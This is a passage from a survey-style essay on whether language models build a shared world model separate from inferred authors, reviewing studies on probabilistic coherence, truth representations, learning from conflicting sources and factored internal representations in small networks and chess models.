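Even averaged probabilities can be exploitable when the context changes. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for two equally common authors, one of whom asserts a claim $\varphi$ while the other denies it. Each author has a typical style, and $\rho$ measures how strongly style reveals the author. In the two styles $c_1$ and $c_2$, the ideal predictor gives

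$$q(\varphi; c_1) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad q(\varphi; c_2) = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho = 0.6$, these probabilities are 80% and 20%. A trader can sell the model a $1 bet on $\varphi$ for 80 cents in one style and buy the same bet back for 20 cents in the other, making a sure profit of 60 cents. More data would not remove the gap, because the predictor is already ideal.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing, but points out that rephrasing a question gives no new evidence about $\varphi$. The answer should therefore stay the same if the model is supposed to report on the world, but change if it is supposed to predict text. The proof does not require $\varphi$ to be a factual claim. If the authors disagreed about whether A is better than B, the model would favour A in one style and B in the other.

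### Coherence within one conversation

In Goldstein's examples, the model is asked each question separately. In a single conversation, its earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing, and the difficulty can disappear. If A and B can't both happen, a capable model that has already given A a probability of 30% and B a probability of 40% could infer that the only consistent answer for "A or B" is 70%.

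In the three-author example, this could happen by inference alone. Once the model has chosen A over B, only the first and third authors remain possible. They disagree about B and C, so the next choice is equally likely to be B or C. If the model picks B, only the first author remains, who prefers A to C. If it picks C, only the third remains, who prefers C to A. Neither path ends in a cycle. The same process keeps the beliefs consistent. Affirming that the bridge is open rules out the third author, and the answer about the tunnel then determines whether the model affirms that both are open. This relies on the model treating its earlier answers as the work of one author, which is reasonable because most documents have only one.

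Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found something similar in GPT-OSS-120B, a post-trained model. Its forecasts of a stock's next-day return were nearly coherent when it answered 14 related questions in one query, but exploitable when it answered them separately.

Goldstein concludes that if there is an agent, it may be the "agent of the context" rather than the underlying model. Similarly, Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers test for coherence within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree. Andrews recommends the same for preferences.

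On this reply, the model is coherent within each conversation but can vary between conversations. If the first question had been about B and C, the model would have chosen B and ruled out the third author instead of the second. Different conversations would therefore produce agents with different beliefs as well as different goals. The claim predicts this variation in goals, but the reply gives no reason to expect beliefs to be more uniform.

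### Whether a predictor ought to be coherent

Another reply is that a model may have coherent internal states even if its outputs are incoherent. Researchers have trained classifiers to estimate whether a sentence is true from a model's internal activations, and these estimates can differ from what the model writes. Goldstein objects that such states do not work as beliefs, because a model selects an output for its probability, whereas a person's beliefs combine with desires to produce action. He grants that a network could in principle contain something like beliefs and desires that control its token probabilities, but argues that its outputs would still lack the coherence expected of rational action.

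The objection matters for whether a model is an agent, but less for whether it has shared storage, because shared storage doesn't require coherent outputs. Exploitable outputs are therefore poor evidence against a shared world model.

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it. They argue that base models are closer to the toaster. A false belief is defective, but imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective for being false. An internal state in a base model does its job if it helps to predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world could do that well.

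The training text is also inconsistent, so a model that learns it properly may have to give inconsistent answers. Hofweber and colleagues contrast this with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions. The contrast is less sharp if the writers' beliefs come partly from that world, but a base model still has to predict the contradictions in their text.

They think the situation changes when developers train a model to be truthful. Its internal states then acquire truth as a standard, and coherence norms follow. To apply those norms, they define the model's credence in a claim as

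$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of answering "yes" to "Is it the case that p?", and $ds(p)$ is the total for "no". By this measure, the model with three authors has credences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the same model is coherent when judged by its credences and incoherent when judged by its greedy answers. Coherence is not automatic, however. If the training text is inconsistent enough, a base model could give both p and not-p a credence above 50%.

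The argument that truthful models should be probabilistically coherent comes from the philosopher James Joyce. He showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. For example, if a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p, its squared errors add up to $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.50.

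This argument does separate beliefs from goals, because it requires a fact that credences can be closer to or further from. Preferences can also be incoherent, as the money pump shows, but one ranking of outcomes can be more accurate than another only if some ranking is correct. However, the difference depends on beliefs aiming at truth, and on this account prediction training alone does not give a model that aim.

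Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what raters believe rather than what is true, which weakens their account. They also note that inconsistent answers from a post-trained model are hard to interpret, because the model might be failing to meet a norm of coherence or correctly reproducing inconsistent text.

### When pooling beats every author

Greedy selection can also make a model better than any of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study a model trained on the choices of $k$ experts who face the same situations. The ideal predictor is the average of the experts' probabilities, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. If a reward function $R$ measures how good the choices are, then

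$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that samples directly from its predictions therefore cannot beat the best expert in this setting.

The model can beat the best expert at a lower temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely outputs. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy selection of the most likely output, which amounts to a vote among the experts. By the theorem, sampling at all sufficiently low temperatures beats the best expert if and only if greedy selection does.

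Three hypothetical chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one favourite mistake. If their mistakes are all different, averaging their move probabilities gives the best move 40% and each mistake 20%. Sampling from this average finds the best move 40% of the time, while greedy selection, which always picks the most probable move, finds it every time. If all three players make the same mistake, that mistake gets 60%, and greedy selection always chooses it.

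Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks of 50 million parameters, trained to predict human games from the online server Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, not the board positions. Each network trained on games by players rated no higher than a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, neither played better than the best players it was trained on.

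Most of the gains came from a small share of positions. The low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

The 1500 model did not surpass its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players in that data did not make varied enough mistakes. In positions common enough to measure, moves were most diverse in the 1000 data, less diverse in the 1300 data, and least diverse in the 1500 data. This fits the theory, although three data sets cannot rule out other explanations.

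Pooling players' choices of chess move by vote helps because nearly all the players want to win and their mistakes differ. If half of them were trying to lose as quickly as possible, the most common move might help to win in one position and help to lose in the next, so the resulting game would serve neither aim. A predictor would do better to infer from the earlier moves whether a player was trying to win or lose, much as it infers which side an author favours.

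Factual questions can work the same way, with the truth in place of the shared goal. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text by 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. The experts made independent errors, so the correct answer to a question was usually more common than any single wrong one. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it answered over 80% of questions correctly. When it sampled tokens according to their predicted probabilities (a temperature of 1), its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

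Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote then repeats. A model can still outperform its sources if people write more about what they know. For the case of two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both only if each expert tends to write more on the questions where they are the more accurate one. A myth that spreads mainly among people who often write about it would fail this condition.

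## Small models trained on authors who disagree

In theory, errors that differ from author to author should harm a model's answers less than errors that many authors share. This is hard to test on web text because no one knows what each author believed or which claims were true. Several researchers have therefore invented authors and chosen what each one believes. They generate text from these authors, train a small network on it and compare the network's answers with the known correct ones.

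### An encyclopedia with no facts behind it

Andreas's invented encyclopedia has three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without naming the author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and used them to train an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running internal state.

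Knowing the author's type would shorten the code for these articles. Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. Knowing that an author is A-type rules out half of all propositions, which saves 1 bit per proposition, or 10 bits per article. The saving is the same for B-type authors and zero for O-type authors, so it averages 6.7 bits. A label that distinguishes the three types takes 1.6 bits, which leaves a net saving of about 5 bits per article.

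The network learned to infer the author type without labels. When Andreas had it generate articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. He also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to identify the author type at the fifth token of new articles. The probe was right 98% of the time. If each proposition is one token, even an ideal reader would be right only 97.9% of the time, because one O-type article in 16 opens with five propositions from the same set and so looks like the work of an A-type or B-type author.

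Andreas then started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles. It generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. The probe had therefore found information the network could use to choose its next words.

The authors in this experiment differed only in their beliefs, yet the network treated those beliefs as alternatives to select by context, which is how the claim says a model should treat goals. The experiment is good evidence that networks infer who is writing. It cannot show whether a network would single out the truth, because none of the propositions was true and no shared world favoured either side.

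### Truthful agents who resemble one another

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that did have right answers. Simulated authors, called agents, write equations. Each line names the agent, then gives an operation on two numbers and a result. Every operator has two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly picked one as true. If a symbol's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, an agent who applies it to 3 and 2 can truthfully write 5 or falsely write 1. Truthful agents use the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful agents 0% to 20% of the time.

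Joshi and colleagues compared two kinds of corpus, each with four agents. In one, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, while C and D were untruthful about every operator. In the other, each agent was truthful about a separate set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general. The researchers trained a four-layer Transformer on each kind of corpus, with 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. They then trained a linear probe on the network's state at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be true. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half.

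For every number of operators, the probe scored higher when the corpus contained a group of truthful agents. Without such a group, its scores varied more from run to run.

The difference arises because an agent in the first corpus that is right about one operator is probably right about all of them. A single piece of information about each agent therefore improves many predictions, and a probe that finds it with some operators can use it with the rest. In the second corpus, whether an answer is true depends on the combination of agent and operator. For each operator, some agent may well use the true meaning, but nothing links those true meanings to one another, so the network has no general property of truthfulness to learn.

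Because every equation names its agent, the probe could have succeeded by learning that A and B are usually right, even if the network never grouped them together. A second experiment is a better test of grouping. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, while four more agents, D to G, used only the first three. D was untruthful about those three, G was truthful, and E and F were in between. The network then had to predict how D to G would use the fourth operator.

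When A and B were truthful about everything and C was truthful about nothing, the network mostly predicted true answers for G and false ones for D. Its predictions for E and F varied much more across ten repetitions. When A, B and C were each truthful about a different pair of operators, the predictions showed no clear pattern. The network even predicted false answers for G, because the agent G most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator.

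Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network identifies a type of agent and then computes one answer, or computes both answers and selects one. They trained separate probes to read the true answer and the false answer just before the network produced either. Depending on the agent, the probes recovered the true answer for 92% to 100% of equations and the false answer for 79% to 96%. Control probes, which looked for the answer to an unrelated operation, succeeded only 24% to 48% of the time. The network therefore seems to compute both answers, even for an agent who nearly always gives only one of them. It stores both systems of arithmetic for use across agents, and the context determines which one it uses.

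As in the bit-counting example, though, nothing in this corpus marks the true meanings as true. Joshi and colleagues chose them at random and made the false meanings equally hard to compute. They leave open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text, and point out that real truthful authors do not agree on every fact.

### A truth signal without named authors

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation that doesn't need recognisable groups of authors. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can use the truth of one statement to predict the next.

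They tested this with texts that each contain two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$, both statements are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both answers at random. The texts have no author names and no differences in style. When there are many possible answers, knowing whether a text is truthful reduces the cost of the second answer by

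$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) \text{ bits}$$

The saving is 1 bit per text if half of the texts are true. In the main experiment, 99% were true, so the saving was only 0.08 bits per text.

That small gain was enough for a one-layer Transformer to learn to represent truth. It learned the facts within the first 1,000 training batches. At that stage, it predicted the correct second answer with near certainty, even when the first statement was false. After about 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly separate the network's internal states for true and false texts. Around the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second answer when the first statement was false. The separation appeared later when 99.9% of texts were true, and it did not appear when all of them were.

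The order makes sense because the network detects a false statement by comparing it with the answer it has stored, so it needs a shared table of facts first. That shared table therefore also helps the network estimate how reliable the rest of a text is.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real writing is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2% of the events had definitely not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article that correctly reports a cancelled meeting also describes an event that did not happen, so these labels don't measure authors' mistakes. In a more direct test, Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two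 false ones.

A model may also learn which sources' claims are worth storing in its parameters. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people made-up names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. The training text also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. These answers always agreed with one source's definitions and never with the other's.

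The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, this time without questions and answers. It answered questions about the new names somewhat better when the definition came from the reliable source. But when the researchers asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better still with definitions from a third source that it had not seen in the first stage. Learned trust in the reliable source doesn't account for this result, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it. A source also counted as reliable only because it agreed with other text in the corpus, so the model could come to trust a source that repeated a popular myth.

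### Random errors and consistent errors

Ravfogel and colleagues made their false answers random, but people who are wrong about something often give the same wrong answer. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with shared ones. The training texts were step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation. In the main experiments, half the solutions were correct.

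In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contained a random slip, such as simplifying $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. In the other version, all wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. A model that has learned the false rule can predict the wrong answer as easily as the right one.

The first version of the paper measured how often a model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. With random errors, this happened in 83.1% of pairs. But this score is misleading when a problem has many wrong answers. Suppose there are ten, and a model has no preference for the truth and reproduces the frequencies in the corpus. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer has the higher probability in every comparison.

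The revised version therefore lists every wrong answer $w$ that the error generator could have produced and adds up their probabilities:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_w p(w)}$$

A model that matches the corpus's answer frequencies scores 50%, the null value. A higher score means the model gives wrong answers less probability than their frequency in the corpus.

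On this measure, models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and about 50% when the errors followed one consistent false rule. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, the scores were 59.4% and 50.1%. The models therefore showed a real but modest preference for correct answers over random errors. Against a single sampled error, the correct answer's share would have been 77.6%.

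Results from smaller models are harder to interpret. With 3.5 million parameters, the correct answer's share was only 18.6% in the first corpus. A model that is bad at arithmetic spreads probability over many wrong answers, so this low share doesn't mean that the model preferred errors. In a related test, a model of that size scored 64% even when its training text contained no errors, while one with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%.

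An ideal predictor would score 50% in both versions of the corpus, since half of the solutions are wrong in each. The training objective does not reward the extra nine points, so they must come from how these networks learn. If every problem had a 59–41 split, distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones would take about 1.02 bits per problem instead of 1, so training would push the model very weakly back towards 50%. The networks may favour correct solutions because they can apply a correct method to a new problem but cannot anticipate a random slip.

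Krestnikov found a larger difference when the models generated solutions by greedy selection, which takes the most probable option at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with a consistent false rule. When errors are random, the correct answer can be the most probable one even with less than half of the total probability, as with the chess players whose mistakes differed. Krestnikov therefore treats the result as a difference in behaviour and not as evidence of a preference for truth.

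Models also failed to favor the truth over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed names in half of a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, always replacing a given name with the same false one. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The simple comparison was fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

### Errors with a pattern that the model can learn

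Many real errors are neither random nor products of one simple rule. To study such cases, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer a problem would get. A false solution gave $a \times b$ plus an offset. In the easiest case, the offset was looked up in a fixed table of ten, using the last digit of one number in the problem. For instance, 23 × 14 would come out as 329 instead of 322 if the digit 3 meant an offset of 7. Harder cases used the last digits of two or three numbers, or a calculation with every number in the problem.

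The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability on problems that did not appear in training. A dash marks a combination that Krestnikov did not run.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers, by a pattern no model learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | – |
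| From two last digits | 49.2% | – |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The correct answer did best when the model could not predict the error and worst when the error followed a pattern the model could partly learn. A regular pattern made a difference only if the model could learn it: one error pattern, which used every number in the problem, was completely regular but had the same effect as random error because no model learned it.

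At 43.4%, the correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, and it had 65.1% of the probability given to those two. On a problem that matched both averages, the model would give about 43% of the probability to the correct answer, about 23% to that wrong answer, and the remaining third to wrong answers that the corpus would not have used there. The model may have shifted towards the false system, or it may only have become less confident about the correct one. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the trained models, so could not tell which. The two corpora also contained different problems, which may account for part of the difference.

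The advantage over random errors also depends on the network's design. The larger models in the table have a newer design than the 86-million-parameter ones. In the same series of tests, a 413-million-parameter model of the older design scored 51.2%, which is too close to the null to count as a preference.

### Frequency and the withdrawn claims

An error's frequency matters most when the error is consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, they preferred it in 90% of pairs. Random errors had to be much more common to have a comparable effect. In one test, each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different wrong ones. The correct solutions made up a fifth of the corpus, but models with 86 million parameters gave them 36% of the probability.

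The first version of the paper also claimed that the preference for correct answers grows with the number of bits needed to describe the false system, but Krestnikov later withdrew this claim. The main evidence for it came from wrong solutions that followed one of several false rules, chosen at random for each problem. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution rose from 46.6% to 88.3%. But more rules also mean more possible wrong answers, each with less probability. When the correct answer was compared with all the wrong answers together, its share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.

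Two other claims also failed. The first was that consistent errors push the preference for correct answers below chance, an apparent effect that arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average. The second was that the preference for correct answers over random errors exists at every model size.

The finding about consistent rules also has an exception. In a separate experiment with a single false rule of a different kind, models of every size preferred the correct answer more than 50% of the time, with a rate of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov does not know which property of a rule decides the outcome. Built-in checks may also weaken a consistent error. When some steps checked results against another type of problem, the smallest models preferred correct solutions in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. The simple pair comparison used here may overstate the effect.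 If the result holds up, it would support the idea that false beliefs are harder to maintain when they have consequences elsewhere.

These experiments do not show that compression causes the preference. Krestnikov compressed the solutions with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and across nine conditions the correct solutions tended to win more pairs when the wrong ones compressed less well. But four of these conditions used several false rules, which inflates the number of wins. Judged by the correct answer's share, the relationship appeared to reverse in the experiment with one to ten rules, although five data points are too few to be sure. The paper now presents compression as an interpretation rather than a measured result. Predictability explains the remaining pattern better, but it is hard to separate from compressibility because a pattern that a model can learn also takes fewer bits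 to store.

The experiments suggest that a network can discount scattered errors but keeps organised ones. Andreas's network kept both the A-type and B-type beliefs, the network trained by Joshi and colleagues computed both the true and the false answers, and in most of Krestnikov's tests the correct rule had no clear advantage over a consistent false one. Keeping a false system is different from adopting it as the model's own belief, since the network can still select the true system when the context indicates which one applies.

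None of these invented authors had goals, so the experiments test only the claim about beliefs. Their results fit the earlier bit counts, where the way to code a shared error in the fewest bits was also the way to code a goal.

### Combining facts from different authors

Besides helping a model discount errors, a shared picture of the world could let it combine facts that no single author knew together. Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew one small part of an invented network of facts and wrote nothing false. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's currency. Naming the currency of the person's birth country requires both facts.

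They trained a model with one billion parameters on the experts' paragraphs, along with up to 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could have known. On questions that needed facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time. Guessing from which names and relations often appear together would have scored about 20%. Describing the single facts in more varied wording raised the model's score to 37%.

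The model answered nearly all questions about single facts correctly, so it had stored what both experts knew, but it often could not connect the two facts within one prediction. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate fact first. A single network can therefore hold many authors' knowledge and still combine it only some of the time.

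## Whether networks store the situation and the author separately

A network might learn every combination of situation and author as a separate case. The argument for unified beliefs holds only if the network instead represents the situation once and combines that representation with what it has inferred about the author. Researchers have looked for this arrangement inside small networks, where they know exactly what the network should track.

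### Inferring the source

The biased coins that Riechers and colleagues used can illustrate how a predictor infers the source of a text. Suppose one coin is drawn at random from three, which land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and is then tossed repeatedly. After each toss, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each coin by that coin's probability of producing the result, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

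| Tosses so far | Weight on 25% coin | Weight on 50% coin | Weight on 75% coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Heads | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 58.3% |
| Heads, heads | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Heads, tails | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The first and last rows have the same prediction but different weights. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 58.3% for the first row and 57.5% for the last. A network that stored only its latest prediction could not reproduce this difference, so a network also has to track which sources remain plausible.

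Riechers and colleagues describe written text as ambiguous at the levels of language, genre, author and attitude. A word that only one source uses rules out all the others at once, but it may take many sentences to tell apart two authors who use the same words with slightly different frequencies. A network can therefore determine the language with certainty after a few tokens and still not have determined the author's attitude by the end of the page.

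### Tracking five hidden processes

Suppose a network is unsure whether a bridge is open and which of two parties the author supports. The probabilities of the four combinations add up to 1, so tracking them all takes three numbers, while tracking the bridge and the author separately takes two. The difference grows quickly with the number of unknowns.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which method networks use. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel and merged the five outputs at each step into a single token. Nothing in the data indicated that each of the 432 possible tokens had five parts. An ideal predictor needs two numbers to track each process. For three of the processes, these are the probabilities of two of the three hidden states, which determine the third. Tracking all combinations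 together takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes $5 \times (3-1) = 10$.

The researchers trained four-layer Transformers on these sequences and measured how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations. The number started at about 100 and settled at 11. By the same measure, separate tracking should need 10 directions and joint tracking 135. The main network's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for full joint tracking. But a network with 480 gave a similar result, so lack of room doesn't explain the separation.

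To find where the network represented each process, Shai and colleagues varied that process's output and held the other four fixed. Each process mainly affected its own pair of directions, and these pairs were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). When two pairs are orthogonal, a network can change its estimate of one process without changing its estimate of the other. The separation was already present in the network's first step, which converts each token into a list of numbers.

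### When separate tracking loses nothing

Separate tracking is lossless if each token updates the beliefs about each process independently. In symbols, the condition is

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_5^{(x)}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix that updates beliefs about the whole system when token $x$ appears, $T_n^{(x)}$ does the same for process $n$ alone, and $\otimes$ combines the separate matrices into one. If beliefs about the processes also start out independent, they remain independent however long the text gets.

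The condition allows one process to influence another, as long as the influence passes through the visible tokens. Shai and colleagues trained a network on a chain of processes, where each process's behaviour depended on the outputs of the earlier ones. The network still used about 10 dimensions.

Facts and authors can easily violate the condition. Suppose a predictor doesn't know whether a bridge is open or whether an author is reliable, and considers both equally likely either way. A reliable author tells the truth about the bridge 90% of the time and an unreliable one 10% of the time. The author then writes that the bridge is open, and the probabilities become:

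| | Reliable author | Unreliable author |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | 45% | 5% |
| Bridge closed | 5% | 45% |

The bridge still has a 50% chance of being open and the author a 50% chance of being reliable, so separate records of the two would not change. But the predictor has learned that the two are correlated. If a later sentence proves that the author is reliable, the chance that the bridge is open rises to 90%. A predictor with only separate records would leave that chance at 50%, and its loss on a trustworthy report about the bridge would average 1 bit instead of 0.469.

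The problem disappears if the bridge is already known to be open. The statement is then evidence only about the author, and the probability that the author is reliable rises to 90%. Many of the facts in the argument for unified beliefs are like this. Paris is in the same place in every document, so a model can store its location in its parameters instead of treating it as uncertain. Separate tracking is also safe if the text establishes a fact before the author reacts to it, because the fact then influences the reaction through visible tokens. The condition is most likely to fail for document-specific questions that the text leaves open, such as whether a witness saw what she describes.

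Goals meet the condition more easily than beliefs. An author's belief about the bridge depends on the bridge even before the author writes anything, but a preference between two parties does not, so a model can track the preference separately from the start. This no longer holds when an author makes claims to serve a goal. If the unreliable author in the table wants to mislead readers, every number stays the same, and the goal is now tied to the fact.

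Shai and colleagues also tested what networks do when tracking the processes separately makes predictions less accurate. They replaced some tokens at random, without marking which ones. A predictor then can't tell whether a token carries information about all five processes or none, so its beliefs about each process depend on its beliefs about the others. At every noise level, the networks were using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed close to that number, and with more noise they slowly added dimensions and predicted better. Older recurrent networks also tended to track the processes separately, though less sharply in the larger versions.

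Training therefore seems to produce separate representations first and connect them later, where the connections improve prediction enough. A language model might likewise represent facts and authors separately before connecting them, but the main experiments used sequences of only eight tokens. They also concern the running estimates in a network's activations, so they do not test whether a network stores a constant fact once or several times in its parameters.

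### Agents that respond to each other

Authors act on the world and reply to one another, which a one-way chain can't represent. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents in a loop, where each agent perceives the other's actions. Each agent is a simple random machine with a hidden memory and no goals. If the agents' initial states are independent and the record includes both agents' actions, an ideal observer can track each agent separately without losing information. In the paper's main example, this takes 5 dimensions, compared with 11 for tracking the agents jointly.

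The researchers trained a four-layer Transformer to predict both agents' actions, then used linear probes to read the ideal observer's beliefs about each agent from the network's activations. The probes achieved an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input. When the two agents swapped roles, $R^2$ was already at least 0.83 before training. Still, training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

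A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. They then compared the network's next prediction with what an ideal observer would predict from the new pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal observer's. Partial edits produced predictions in between, so the network had not merely memorised a response to each belief it met in training.

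In another experiment, between two and five agents passed messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Tracking five agents jointly could take up to $9^5 - 1 = 59{,}048$ dimensions, while tracking them separately takes at most 40. With three or more agents, the number of directions the network used differed by at most one from the number needed for separate tracking. By the same measure, joint tracking would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

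The method did not work for every process. In two loops that included a different kind of agent, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three of four cases. In the fourth, the edit moved the prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues had used probes to find beliefs in these networks but could not reliably change them, and they do not know why.

The argument about authors faces a more serious problem when the record leaves something out, which the paper calls coarse-graining. Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the network. An ideal observer then has to consider what those actions might have been, which ties together its beliefs about the two agents. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in those beliefs rose from 8 to about 22. In trained networks, the corresponding average rose from 16 to about 27. The network that saw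 less needed more dimensions in all ten comparisons, but there was no consistent difference at a threshold of 80%.

Most writing is an incomplete record of what passes between its author and the world. For example, a reader sees what someone wrote about a bridge, but not what that person saw at the river. The proof that an observer can track author and world separately assumes a complete record, so it doesn't apply directly to ordinary documents.

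Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents in a loop. A text can therefore always be described as the product of an author and a world responding to each other, so finding two separate parts inside a network doesn't prove that two separate things produced its data. The description is useful only if the parts are simpler than the whole. So far, the evidence that networks use this simplicity comes from small models trained on artificial sequences.

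### One chessboard for players of every strength

An older experiment used records of real human behaviour. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million games from the server Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Each game was a string of characters, and the networks were trained only to predict the next character, without being given the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The board position corresponds to the situation that authors share, and a player's strength is a hidden property of the author.

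Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece on either side. Other probes used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050. The table also gives results for networks with random parameters, since a probe can do fairly well just by learning, for example, that many squares are empty.

| Network | Accuracy for squares | Accuracy for strength |
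|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, random | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The strength test left out players with middling ratings, which made it easier. When the probes estimated exact ratings, their average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network. Most ratings in the data fell between 1550 and 1900, so even crude guesses were usually close.

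The two kinds of information were easiest to read at different depths. Accuracy for the board peaked at layer 12 of the larger network and layer 6 of the smaller one, while accuracy for strength peaked at the final layer in both. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the position and a range of possible moves while it estimates the player's strength, and that this estimate influences the predicted move near the end. That would fit the argument, which requires a single representation of the board and a choice of move that depends on the player, but the layer at which accuracy peaks is only weak evidence for this arrangement.

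Interventions provide a stronger test. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and, without changing the text of the game, removed it from the internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also made the network's record of some other pawns less distinct.

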